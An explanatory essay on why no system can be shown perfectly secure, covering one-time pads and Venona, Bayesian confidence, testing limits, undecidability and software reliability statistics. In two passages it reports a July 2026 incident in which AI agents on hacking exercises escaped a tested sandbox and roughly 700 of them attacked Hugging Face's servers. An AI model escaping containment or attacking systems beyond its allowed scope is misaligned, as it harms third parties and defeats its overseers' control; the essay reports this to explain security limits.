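# Why no system can be shown to be perfectly secure, and how evidence of security accumulates

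## What does it mean to call a system perfectly secure?

A system is perfectly secure if no attack on it exists. Engineers and vendors rarely claim this outright, but "unbreakable", "unhackable" and "provably secure" come close, and people rely on such words when deciding where to keep money, medical records and state secrets. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), an early and influential survey, sorts the harms into three kinds: an intruder reads information without permission, changes it, or keeps authorized users from reaching it. The paper calls preventing all of these "a negative kind of requirement". Anyone who claims to have met it must show that they have anticipated every possible threat.

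### The basic terms, on a login page

For the login page of an imaginary online bank, the *system* is everything involved in logging customers in: the page, the program behind it, the stored passwords and the computer that holds them. A *specification* states precisely what the system must always or never do. For example, it must never show an account to anyone who has not typed that account's password. The *threat model* lists what the defenders assume attackers know and can do. Here, attackers can send the page any text, as often as they like, but they do not know the password and cannot access the computer directly.

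An *exploit* is an input, or a sequence of actions, that makes the system violate its specification. Suppose the bank's program pastes whatever a visitor types directly into a database command. A visitor may then be able to retrieve the account by typing a fragment of database language in place of a password, and that fragment is an exploit. A *security claim* is the statement that a given class of attackers cannot make a given system violate a given specification.

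All of those parts matter. A thief who phones the help desk and persuades a clerk to reset the password is using an attack outside the threat model. If a thief correctly guesses that the password is the customer's birthday, the system meets its specification by accepting it. The bank would call both of these break-ins, but its security claim could still be true.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, put such claims in logical form. Write $\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$ for the statement that program $P$, run on input $x$ for $s$ steps, has violated the specification. Anyone can settle one such statement by running the program and looking. The program is insecure when at least one input and one running time produce a violation:

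$$\exists x\,\exists s\;\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

It is secure when no input does so, however long the program runs:

$$\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

One exploit is enough to establish the upper formula. The lower one covers every input, including those nobody has thought of. This is why, as Herley (2016) observes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, people can see that a thing is insecure but never that it is secure. In this logical sense, "perfectly secure" means the same as "secure", because an exploit either exists or doesn't. Degrees apply only to how sure someone is that a system is secure.

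### Perfect secrecy

Cryptography has one exact technical use of the word "perfect". Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, defined *perfect secrecy* in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). An eavesdropper usually has some idea beforehand of what a message might be. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext (the scrambled text that travels) gives the eavesdropper no reason to change that idea at all. For every message $m$ and every ciphertext $c$,

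$$P(m \mid c) = P(m)$$

where the left side is the probability of the message once the eavesdropper has seen the ciphertext. Computing power does not come into it. An eavesdropper with unlimited time and machines is no better off than one with a pencil.

The *one-time pad* achieves this. The sender and receiver share a key in advance, a string of random bits as long as the message. The sender compares the message and the key bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits agree and 1 where they differ. The receiver recovers the message by doing the same with the ciphertext and the key.

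Suppose a headquarters can send only four orders, each two bits long. An eavesdropper who knows the general situation assigns these orders the probabilities in the third column below. Headquarters encrypts "advance", which is 01, with the key 11 and sends the ciphertext 10.

| Order | Bits | Probability before | Key that would produce 10 | Probability of this order with that key | Probability after |
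|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 00 | 50% | 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Advance | 01 | 25% | 11 | 6.25% | 25% |
| Retreat | 10 | 15% | 00 | 3.75% | 15% |
| Resupply | 11 | 10% | 01 | 2.5% | 10% |

For each order, exactly one key produces the ciphertext 10, and all four keys are equally likely, so each entry in the fifth column is a quarter of that order's starting probability. The column adds up to 25%, the overall chance of seeing 10, and dividing each entry by that total gives back the probabilities the eavesdropper started with. The theorem is that the same result holds for any ciphertext, any starting probabilities and any message length. Shannon also proved that perfect secrecy needs at least as many keys as there are possible messages, so a long correspondence uses up an equally long supply of key.

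Perfect secrecy hides only the content of a message. The eavesdropper still learns that headquarters sent something. Someone able to tamper with the line can do more harm by changing the ciphertext from 10 to 11. The receiver then applies the key 11 and reads 00, "hold", so the army receives the wrong order even though the secrecy was never broken.

### How Venona read the unreadable

The theorem also requires that the key be random, secret and used only once. Suppose headquarters reuses the key 11 for a second order, "retreat" (10), which gives the ciphertext 01. An eavesdropper who combines the two ciphertexts cancels out the key and gets 11, the combination of the two orders. Only four of the sixteen possible pairs of orders fit this result, and anyone who guesses one order can work out the other.

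Soviet intelligence made this mistake on a large scale. Its clerks used a decimal version of the pad, which *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) describes. A clerk replaced words and phrases with four-digit groups from a codebook, then added the random digits on a pad page to these groups, digit by digit. For a few months in early 1942, the Soviet centre that made the pads printed duplicates of more than 35,000 pages and bound them into separate books, often under different page numbers. Benson and Warner say the reason is unknown, but the Cryptologic Almanac's *VENONA*, a short history from the US National Security Agency, attributes the duplication to the pressure of the German advance on Moscow.

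The US Army had been collecting the Soviet telegrams since 1939 but made no serious attempt to break them until February 1943 because, according to the Cryptologic Almanac, the system was reputed to be unbreakable. That autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs that key had been reused in the trade messages. A year later his colleagues found the same key pages in messages that turned out to be the KGB's. Benson's history, *The Venona Story*, dates the first phrase that the linguist Meredith Gardner extracted from a KGB message to 31 July 1946, though the Almanac has him reading one in February. By December he had recovered a list of scientists working on the atomic bomb. When the project, codenamed Venona, closed in 1980, it had read at least part of about 3,000 messages.

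The theorem held wherever the clerks had used a page only once. Benson records that the translations mark some passages "unrecoverable" because the misuse had not affected them and no analyst could ever solve them. Of the messages the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow, the analysts could read only 49 percent even in their best year, 1944. They could read 1.8 percent of those from 1942, though codebook changes and light traffic also lowered that figure.

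Before the end of 1941, a Soviet agent in Berlin reported that the Germans were working with a captured Soviet codebook. Benson and Warner explain that this did not in itself alarm Moscow, because the security lay in the pad and not in the code, and the KGB did not replace the codebook until late 1943. This reasoning was correct about one-time pads, but it did not consider how the pads were printed. Saltzer and Schroeder later warned that close attention to mechanisms "logically impossible to defeat" may create false confidence in the system as a whole.

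### Truth, proof and confidence

Discussions of security often confuse truth, proof and confidence, which were separate in this case. Whether a security claim is *true* depends on the system, the specification and the attackers, not on what anyone knows. The claim that nobody could read the telegrams became false when clerks began using the duplicate pages, more than a year before anyone noticed. A *proof* is a chain of reasoning from stated assumptions to a conclusion. Shannon's proof, published seven years after the faulty print run, is correct. *Confidence* is how strongly a person believes the claim, and in Moscow it was high.

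A program may also have no exploit even if nobody has proved that it has none, and Kang and Kim point out that some true claims of this kind have no proof within a given system of mathematics. A proof produces confidence only if somebody reads it and believes it. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) quotes the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who called a proof "only one step in the direction of confidence".

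Computers can take over part of checking a proof. A *formal proof* is written in enough detail for a program to check each step against fixed rules. People or AI systems write formal proofs in a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. A small part of this software, the kernel, checks each proof and accepts or rejects it.

Confidence can be put into numbers. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls subjectivist, a probability measures how strongly a person believes something, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The *odds* of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes's rule tells a person how to change those odds in the light of evidence $E$:

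$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis $H$ is true than if it is false.

In the bank example, the security officer thinks it 80 percent likely that the login page has no exploit. An outside tester then attacks the page for a week and finds nothing. If testers of this quality miss an existing exploit one time in four and never report one that isn't there, a clean report has probability 1 when the page is secure and 1/4 when it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds that the page is secure rise from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the officer's confidence rises from 80 to about 94 percent. She could reach 100 percent only with a clean report from a tester who never misses an exploit. If the tester had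 found a working exploit, the likelihood ratio and the odds would both have been zero.

Perfect secrecy can be described in the same terms. Each of the four orders had a one in four chance of producing the ciphertext 10, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and seeing the ciphertext doesn't change the eavesdropper's odds.

### Muehlhauser's argument

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the risks of advanced AI), argued that even a proof cannot remove all the doubt that a clean test leaves. His essay, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, concludes that no system is "provably secure" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that the formal specification captures what people want from the system or that the proof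 contains no error.

A specification can omit a requirement that security depends on. In 2018 Google released a version of Android that included Markup, a tool for cropping pictures. Five years later researchers found that Markup only marked part of the picture as cropped and left the data in the file, so someone who had cropped a card number out of a photograph before sharing it had shared the number anyway. Böhme uses the case to illustrate properties that nobody thinks to require until an attacker exploits their absence. Even a correct proof that Markup displays the chosen rectangle would not have prevented the leak, because the missing requirement was to remove the cropped data from the file.

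Muehlhauser illustrates errors in proofs with a digital signature scheme that Boldyreva and colleagues published in 2007 with a proof of its security. In 2009, Hwang and colleagues showed that an attacker could easily break the scheme. Muehlhauser says the mistake had gone unnoticed even though the proof was only four pages long.

The argument limits how certain we can be that a system is secure, but it gives no reason to think that every system has an exploit. Suppose an engineer is 95 percent sure that a specification is correct and, if it is, 99 percent sure that the proof is too. She should then be about 94 percent sure that the proof establishes what it appears to. The system may be secure even if the specification or proof is wrong, so her confidence in the system's security should be at least 94 percent. Böhme goes further, holding that in general one must assume that any sufficiently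 large software system contains exploitable flaws. That seems a sensible working rule for a defender, but it does not follow from Muehlhauser's two premises.

His two premises, as he words them, also don't quite fit the case of the Soviet pads. Secrecy was the right goal and Shannon's proof is correct, but the proof assumes that pages are never reused, and the Soviet pads contained duplicated pages. Kang and Kim account for such cases by dividing the risk among four conditions that could fail. The program that checks the proof must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying mathematics must be free of contradiction, the definitions must express what people mean by safety, and the system that the proof describes must match the one in use. No proof of safety establishes any of these conditions for itself. The duplicated pages were a failure of the fourth.

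Muehlhauser still considered proofs worthwhile. He wrote that they offer more precision than any other method and work well alongside testing. He also quoted a 2005 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, that a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, so long as the underlying logic is consistent. Muehlhauser worried most about specifications for the systems his institute studied. To prove an advanced AI "friendly", somebody would first have to define friendliness formally, which he thought much harder than specifying what a secure cipher must do.

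## Why can no amount of testing show that the risk is zero?

The bank's security officer could have become certain about her login page only by hiring a tester who never misses an exploit. She has no way to recognize such a tester, because to confirm that he had missed nothing on her page, she would already have to know that it has no exploits left.

One successful attack would refute her security claim, but a million failed attacks can't prove it, because the claim also covers every text that nobody has tried.

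### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of this point comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970), who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ..." He reached this conclusion by considering a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ pairs of such numbers, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones would come up.

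His circuit had too many inputs to try, but Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, prove a stronger result that holds however few inputs a system has. They distinguish obligations, which require some behaviour, from prohibitions, which forbid it. A database may have an obligation to let users save a transaction, and a tester can verify this by watching it happen. It may also have a prohibition against ever saving a malformed transaction. A tester can refute this by seeing one saved, but cannot verify it by observing inputs and outputs, because they are only a sample of the system's behaviour and the tester cannot tell whether the sample is complete. Even if a system has just two possible inputs, the tester cannot rule out that it will respond safely today and unsafely tomorrow without knowing that the same input always produces the same output. Testing can therefore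 establish that a system meets some requirements, but most security requirements are prohibitions.

A fault may also appear only after a long run of inputs. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) considers machines with finitely many internal states. If a tester's longest test has $N$ inputs, a machine that behaves correctly for the first $N$ inputs and wrongly from then on will pass every test. A complete set of tests exists if the tester can assume a limit on the number of states. But the sets that existing methods produce grow exponentially with the number of states allowed beyond those in the specification, and each extra yes-or-no variable in a program can double the number of states.

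Suppose a door lock with buttons for the digits 0 to 9 has a secret twelve-digit master code. The lock needs only four extra yes-or-no variables to track how much of the code someone has entered. A tester who cannot look inside the lock may have to try a trillion codes to find the right one.

Tests of real systems miss faults in the same way. Böhme mentions Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions. Its developers had spent years fuzzing it (running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs), but a careful manual audit was needed to find a one-line error that could have let an attacker shut it down. Kang and Kim discuss a more serious case from July 2026. OpenAI was running AI agents on hacking exercises inside an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents combined several previously unknown flaws to escape through the one component with limited internet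 access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

The other half of Dijkstra's remark, that testing can show the presence of bugs, has also drawn an objection. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) points out that a test may fail because of a fault in some component other than the program. This matters to a programmer looking for the error, but it matters less for a security claim, which covers the whole system, because a fault in any component may let an attacker in.

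### What Turing's theorem adds

A tester who can read the code is better placed than one who only watches inputs and outputs. But Kang and Kim show that, even with access to the code, nobody can write a general security checker, a program that examines any other program, always finishes, and always determines correctly whether an exploit exists.

Their argument starts from the logical form of the question. A statement is $\Sigma_1$ ("sigma-one") if it says that at least one case passes a mechanical check that always finishes, and $\Pi_1$ ("pi-one") if it says that every case passes such a check. "This program has an exploit" is $\Sigma_1$, and "this program is secure" is $\Pi_1$. A case that proves a $\Sigma_1$ statement is called a *witness*. An exploit is a witness to insecurity, but no single run of a program can prove that it is secure, because security is a claim about every case.

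The argument also uses a theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936. In its modern form, the theorem is that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way.

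A general security checker would make a halting checker possible, as the following steps show.

1. Take a program with a known exploit, such as a login page that pastes visitors' text into a database command. Call it $Q$.
2. Take any program $M$ about which somebody wants to know whether it stops.
3. Build a combined program that first imitates $M$ step by step, in a sealed workspace where it can do no harm, and starts $Q$ only if $M$ stops.
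4. If $M$ stops, the combined program goes on to run $Q$, and the known exploit works, though later than before. If $M$ runs forever, $Q$ never starts and no violation occurs.
5. The combined program therefore has an exploit exactly when $M$ stops. A security checker that worked on every program would reveal whether $M$ stops, whatever $M$ was, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

The proof requires a specification that the imitation of $M$ cannot violate, such as "Never show an account to a stranger." It would not work with "Answer every visitor within a second," because imitating $M$ could take longer than that.

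A checker can still eventually find an exploit, if one exists, by trying every combination of input and running time in turn. If none exists, the search never ends, and an observer can never tell whether there is no exploit or the search just hasn't reached it yet.

A cleverer way of choosing attacks does not remove this limit. Kang and Kim consider a search in which a statistical model proposes attacks and a computer tries each one, up to some maximum number. Any exploit that the search reports is real, but it will report "none found" for infinitely many insecure programs. If it failed on only finitely many, there would be a finite list of them, and a search that checked this list before reporting would be right about every program, which is impossible. The proof does not depend on how the model chooses its attacks, so it applies equally to blind guessing and to a model trained on every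 exploit ever written.

The infinitely many programs on which a search fails may look nothing like the ones people use. A better model also finds more exploits in the same time, so its failure to find any is stronger evidence of security, just as a clean report from a good tester gave the bank stronger evidence than one from a poor tester. But no rule for when to stop searching can guarantee, for every program, that no exploits exist when none have been found.

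### Machines with finite memory

Turing's theorem is about idealized machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle someone could decide whether it is secure by examining every state it can reach. Kang and Kim accept that, strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to such a machine. They would call this examination a proof rather than a test, because the examiner knows that the list of states is complete.

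In practice, the list is nearly always too long to go through. The table shows how long it would take to try every combination of a given number of bits at a trillion per second.

| Bits | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 0.004 seconds |
| 54 (Dijkstra's multiplier) | 18 million billion | 5 hours |
| 64 | 18 billion billion | 7 months |
| 128 (a multiplier for two 64-bit numbers) | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | 11 billion billion years |

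At that speed, Dijkstra's 10,000-year task would take an afternoon. But 64-bit multipliers are now ordinary, and testing one completely is much less feasible today than testing his was in 1970. Testing a whole computer completely is hopeless. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has well over 100 billion bits, so the number of its possible states has about 40 billion digits.

Testing every input works for small parts of a system, such as a function that takes a single 32-bit number and always gives the same output for the same input. A designer can also limit the inputs a function has to handle. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, gives the example of a date function that has to be right only within 10,000 years of today. That leaves about 7 million dates, few enough for a computer to try them all. Wayne adds that this may not be enough for security,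 because an attacker may enter a date outside the range. A program can prevent this problem by rejecting all such dates first, provided the rejection works. Another approach is to prove that a function treats all the inputs in some group alike and then test one input from each group.

Kang and Kim apply the same reasoning to sandboxes, which block forbidden actions by the programs inside them. Designers can check every way out of a sandbox if there are finitely many and they can list them. This doesn't show that the list matches the sandbox in use, and in July OpenAI's agents used an unguarded way out.

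### Proving that one program is secure

Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is secure. Similarly, no procedure can determine for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet mathematicians still prove theorems. Dijkstra advised reasoning from a mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

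The usual method is to find an *invariant*, a property that is true when the program starts and that no step of the program can make false. Suppose the bank's specification says that the login page must never check a fourth password for an account after three wrong ones in a row. The program keeps a counter for each account that starts at 0, goes up by 1 after a wrong password and returns to 0 after a right one. The program checks a password only when the counter is below 3. The invariant is that the counter equals the number of wrong passwords since the last right one.

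The counter always equals the number of wrong passwords entered in a row. Both numbers are 0 at the start. A wrong password raises both by 1, and a right one returns both to 0, so they stay equal. After three wrong passwords in a row, the counter is therefore 3, and the program will not check a fourth. This argument covers every possible sequence of attempts, including sequences longer than any test.

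A proof of a security claim is a witness to the $\Sigma_1$ statement that the claim has a proof. A search for a proof may therefore end with a definite yes, whereas an unlimited search for exploits in a secure program never ends. The result applies to the program as the proof describes it, which may differ from the system in use.

Finding proofs takes work, even with tools, and the tools are imperfect. Böhme divides program analysis into methods that report some nonexistent flaws and methods that miss some real ones. Wayne wrote a short function to find the item before a given one in a list, but it failed when the given item came first. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, caught the mistake. After Wayne fixed it, Dafny warned that the program might look for the last item of an empty list, although the list could not be empty at that point. Dafny would have needed extra hints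 in the code to prove this. Wayne concludes that a little testing may find a real bug, while a little proving often achieves nothing.

### Why defences accumulate

Herley also concludes from this asymmetry that no observation can refute a common kind of security advice, "you must do X to be secure". To refute it, someone would have to produce a system that is secure without X. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, because security includes the absence of future harm.

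Herley gives the example of password length. At the time of writing, he had used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not refute the rule that passwords must be longer, because a thief might still guess his tomorrow. If that happened, people would take it as support for the rule. News of an attack can therefore add a measure to the list of things everyone must do, but going without an attack, for however many years, cannot remove a measure from the list.

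Rules that are sensible one at a time can then become impossible to follow together. Using a different password for each account is enough to keep a breach at one site from spreading to others. But Herley cites a calculation that someone who does this for 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords must remember 4,525 bits, as much as the first 1,362 digits of pi. The passwords account for 4,000 bits, and the rest is for remembering which password belongs to which account. Password managers make this rule workable. But if every such rule is called "necessary", people have no grounds for deciding which to drop when they cannot follow them all.

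The milder claim that a measure "improves" security is almost as hard to refute. Passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than those on ships without them until a ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a defence against it helps.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the thesis of Herley's paper "both true and not true" in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He agreed that it is easier to demand that all air passengers take off their shoes, or to add four more rounds of scrambling to a cipher, than to argue for the reverse. But he noted that security measures accumulate this way when budgets and processing speed do not limit them. He also thought that people can estimate what different measures cost and achieve,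 and choose between them, though this is "more of an art than a science".

Herley replied in the comments that he favoured such comparisons. He worried that when a measure has no visible benefit, its defenders can always say that a sufficiently motivated attacker would make it necessary. Schneier's point shows that organizations can drop a measure because it costs too much, but not that they can ever discover it was unnecessary, so Herley's logical claim still holds.

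### Claims that can be tested

Claims become testable when the people making them commit to details. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot observed in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* that if a theory rules out X under assumptions A, B and C, a single case of X under those assumptions refutes it.

How strong a password needs to be depends mostly on the threat model. Suppose, as Herley and van Oorschot do for illustration, that an attacker has stolen the retailer's file of scrambled passwords and can make $10^{14}$ guesses. There are only about 309 million sequences of six lower-case letters, so he will certainly find Herley's password. If the password were eleven random letters, his chance would be less than 3 percent. Suppose instead that he must guess on the retailer's login page, which locks the account after ten wrong attempts. If Herley chose his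 six letters at random, the attacker's chance is about one in 31 million. Once the threat model is fixed, we can calculate whether a longer password is needed.

The threat model itself is harder to test. If we assume that an attacker cannot make more than $10^{14}$ guesses, an attacker who makes more will prove us wrong. But Herley points out that nothing can disprove the assumption that an attacker can steal the file, because a theft that has not happened may still happen. A pessimistic threat model can therefore justify extra defences indefinitely.

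Researchers can still test the reasons people give for a defence. Many organizations make staff change their passwords regularly, assuming that someone who knows an old password cannot work out the new one. Herley and van Oorschot cite an experiment in which many new passwords were easy to guess from the old ones. Another common rule, requiring digits and special characters, dates from a 1978 recommendation meant to push people towards random-looking passwords. For three decades hardly anyone checked whether the rule had this effect, and later studies, including one using data from 70 million Yahoo users, found that it does not.

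These findings remove the main reason to believe that the rules are necessary, which is often enough to make a decision. They do not refute that claim, because they do not prove that anyone is secure without the rules.

Böhme proposes making this kind of refutation routine. Engineers protect a system with a method such as testing or proof, then invite people to attack it, for example by paying for exploits. When an attack succeeds, they repair the system and correct whatever led the method to miss the flaw. After the leak from Google's Markup, for instance, the specification of a cropping tool should require it to delete the cropped data.

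In Böhme's written procedure, the cycle ends when no counterexample exists. Engineers can only observe that nobody has found one recently, so they must decide for themselves when to stop.

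## How much confidence does a clean record give?

When engineers stop looking for flaws, they usually have a *clean record*, a period of testing or use in which nobody observed a failure. A clean record makes it unlikely that the system fails often, and statisticians can calculate how unlikely.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of its inputs, and each trial uses a fresh input picked at random from those that arise in ordinary use. The program passes one trial with probability $1-p$ and $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a long clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

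$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. A tester needs ten times as many clean trials to support a limit ten times lower.

Statisticians call this a bound "at 95 percent confidence", meaning that a program with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95 percent of such tests. That is slightly different from being 95 percent sure that the rate is below the bound. An assessor who initially thought every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely would end up about 95 percent sure, but one with good reason to distrust the program would be less sure after the same trials.

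The rule also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the program will receive later, that the trials are independent, and that someone would have noticed a failure.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that a system at this limit has about a 10 percent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to carry many such systems.

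If each hour counts as one trial, the rule of three requires 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

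Systems that seldom have to act can be tested more quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure for testing time drops from 1.1 million years to 16 months. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would save no time.

Repairing the program during testing doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults one at a time. After one repair, a program failed on 98 percent of its inputs, and after six it failed on fewer than one in a thousand. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target, and testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last fault.

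Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

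Both papers conclude that nobody could demonstrate such low failure rates for complex software before putting it into use. A large enough record can come only from running many copies for years, and it may not last. Bell telephone switches in the United States, for example, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can still measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that standards that don't require this may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit, although other writers often credited them with one. What testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget.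 By 2011 cheap computers could simulate far more trials, but this made other doubts more important. If the program that checks the answers is based on the same misunderstanding as the program under test, it will accept the resulting wrong answers no matter how many trials are run.

Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ each time it had to act. A later reactor design needed $10^{-9}$, which raises the number of clean trials needed from 30 million to 3 billion.

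### The role of prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also considers how long software that has already run for a time $t_0$ without failing will continue to do so. For an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it survives for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, a system has a one in two chance of another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of another 9,000. The chance of another billion clean hours reaches one half only after a billion have been observed.

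Stronger initial beliefs reduce the amount of testing needed, but then the confidence comes mostly from those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but she can test it for only a thousand. She must more or less believe it has those odds before the test begins.

She might base such a belief on the past success of the method used to develop the software. If the method met its target in all $n$ earlier projects, and she had no opinion about it before then, the probability that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes in a row, there is still a one in twelve chance that the new product falls short.

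A different kind of prior belief is that the program has no faults at all. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults will never develop any. The *probability of perfection* is the degree of belief that a program contains no fault that could make it violate its specification. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice supports this belief more directly than it supports any particular failure rate, because engineers who follow it try to avoid or remove every fault.

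Call the initial probability of perfection $q$, and suppose that if the program is faulty, its failure rate is $p$. A perfect program is certain to pass $n$ trials, while a faulty one passes them with probability $(1-p)^n$. By Bayes's rule, the probability of perfection after $n$ clean trials is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)^n}$$

The table uses $q = 50$ percent and $n = 10{,}000$. Its last column gives the probability that the program will also pass the next 10,000 trials.

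| Failure rate if faulty | Chance that a faulty program passes 10,000 trials | Probability of perfection afterwards | Chance of passing 10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% | 52.5% | 95.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.0% | 50.2% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 99.99% | 50.0% | 99.995% |

The trials almost rule out a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 inputs. They provide practically no evidence about one that causes a failure once in 100 million, because a program with that fault would almost certainly have passed them too. Such a rare fault hardly matters over the next 10,000 inputs, but over a billion it would cause about ten failures on average. Believing that a program is perfect is therefore most useful when the program must work for a very long time.

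Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby applied the idea to a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut a plant down, in a paper that the 2011 article cites. Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99 percent sure that the second, much simpler channel is perfect. The whole system can fail only if the main channel fails and the second is imperfect. Whether the second channel is perfect doesn't depend on the demand, so a failure of the main channel on one demand doesn't make the second channel more likely to be imperfect. The engineers can therefore multiply 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 100, which gives at most one failure in a million demands. They couldn't do this with only a failure rate for the second channel, because the same inputs might defeat both channels. They must still make sure that a single mistaken assumption has not made both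 figures too optimistic.

### Assuming the worst

To use the formula for perfection, an assessor needs a value for $p$, which she doesn't know. Researchers, many of them at City St George's, University of London, have developed a method called *conservative Bayesian inference* to deal with this. The assessor states only the beliefs she can justify. The method then selects, from all the complete sets of beliefs consistent with these, the one least favourable to the claim.

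In the table, the chance of passing another 10,000 trials is lowest, at 83 percent, when the failure rate is about 1 in 11,000. It is high for very frequent failures, which the test would have exposed, and for very rare ones, which are unlikely to occur in the next 10,000 trials. An assessor who can justify only a 50 percent belief in perfection can therefore claim at least an 83 percent chance of passing, whatever the failure rate of a faulty program. An observer with no prior opinion could claim only a 50 percent chance after the same record.

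An assessor who specifies less of her starting belief usually needs more testing to reach the same confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be 99 percent sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands. If she starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, she needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If she uses only the probabilities that this starting belief gives to three ranges of failure rate (below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000), she needs 46,861 in the worst case. Most of the confidence she gained from the shorter test came from details of her starting belief that she may have had no evidence for.

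A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. An assessor who had justified no other belief about the program can then claim nothing, however many successes follow. To make a claim after a failure, she needs evidence that the program is very reliable even if it is imperfect. In the example with three ranges, one failure raises the total number of demands needed from 46,861 to 52,320.

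Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that, after engineers repair a fault, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the repair made no difference than to start counting again from zero. Even this assumption may be too optimistic, because a repair can introduce a worse fault.

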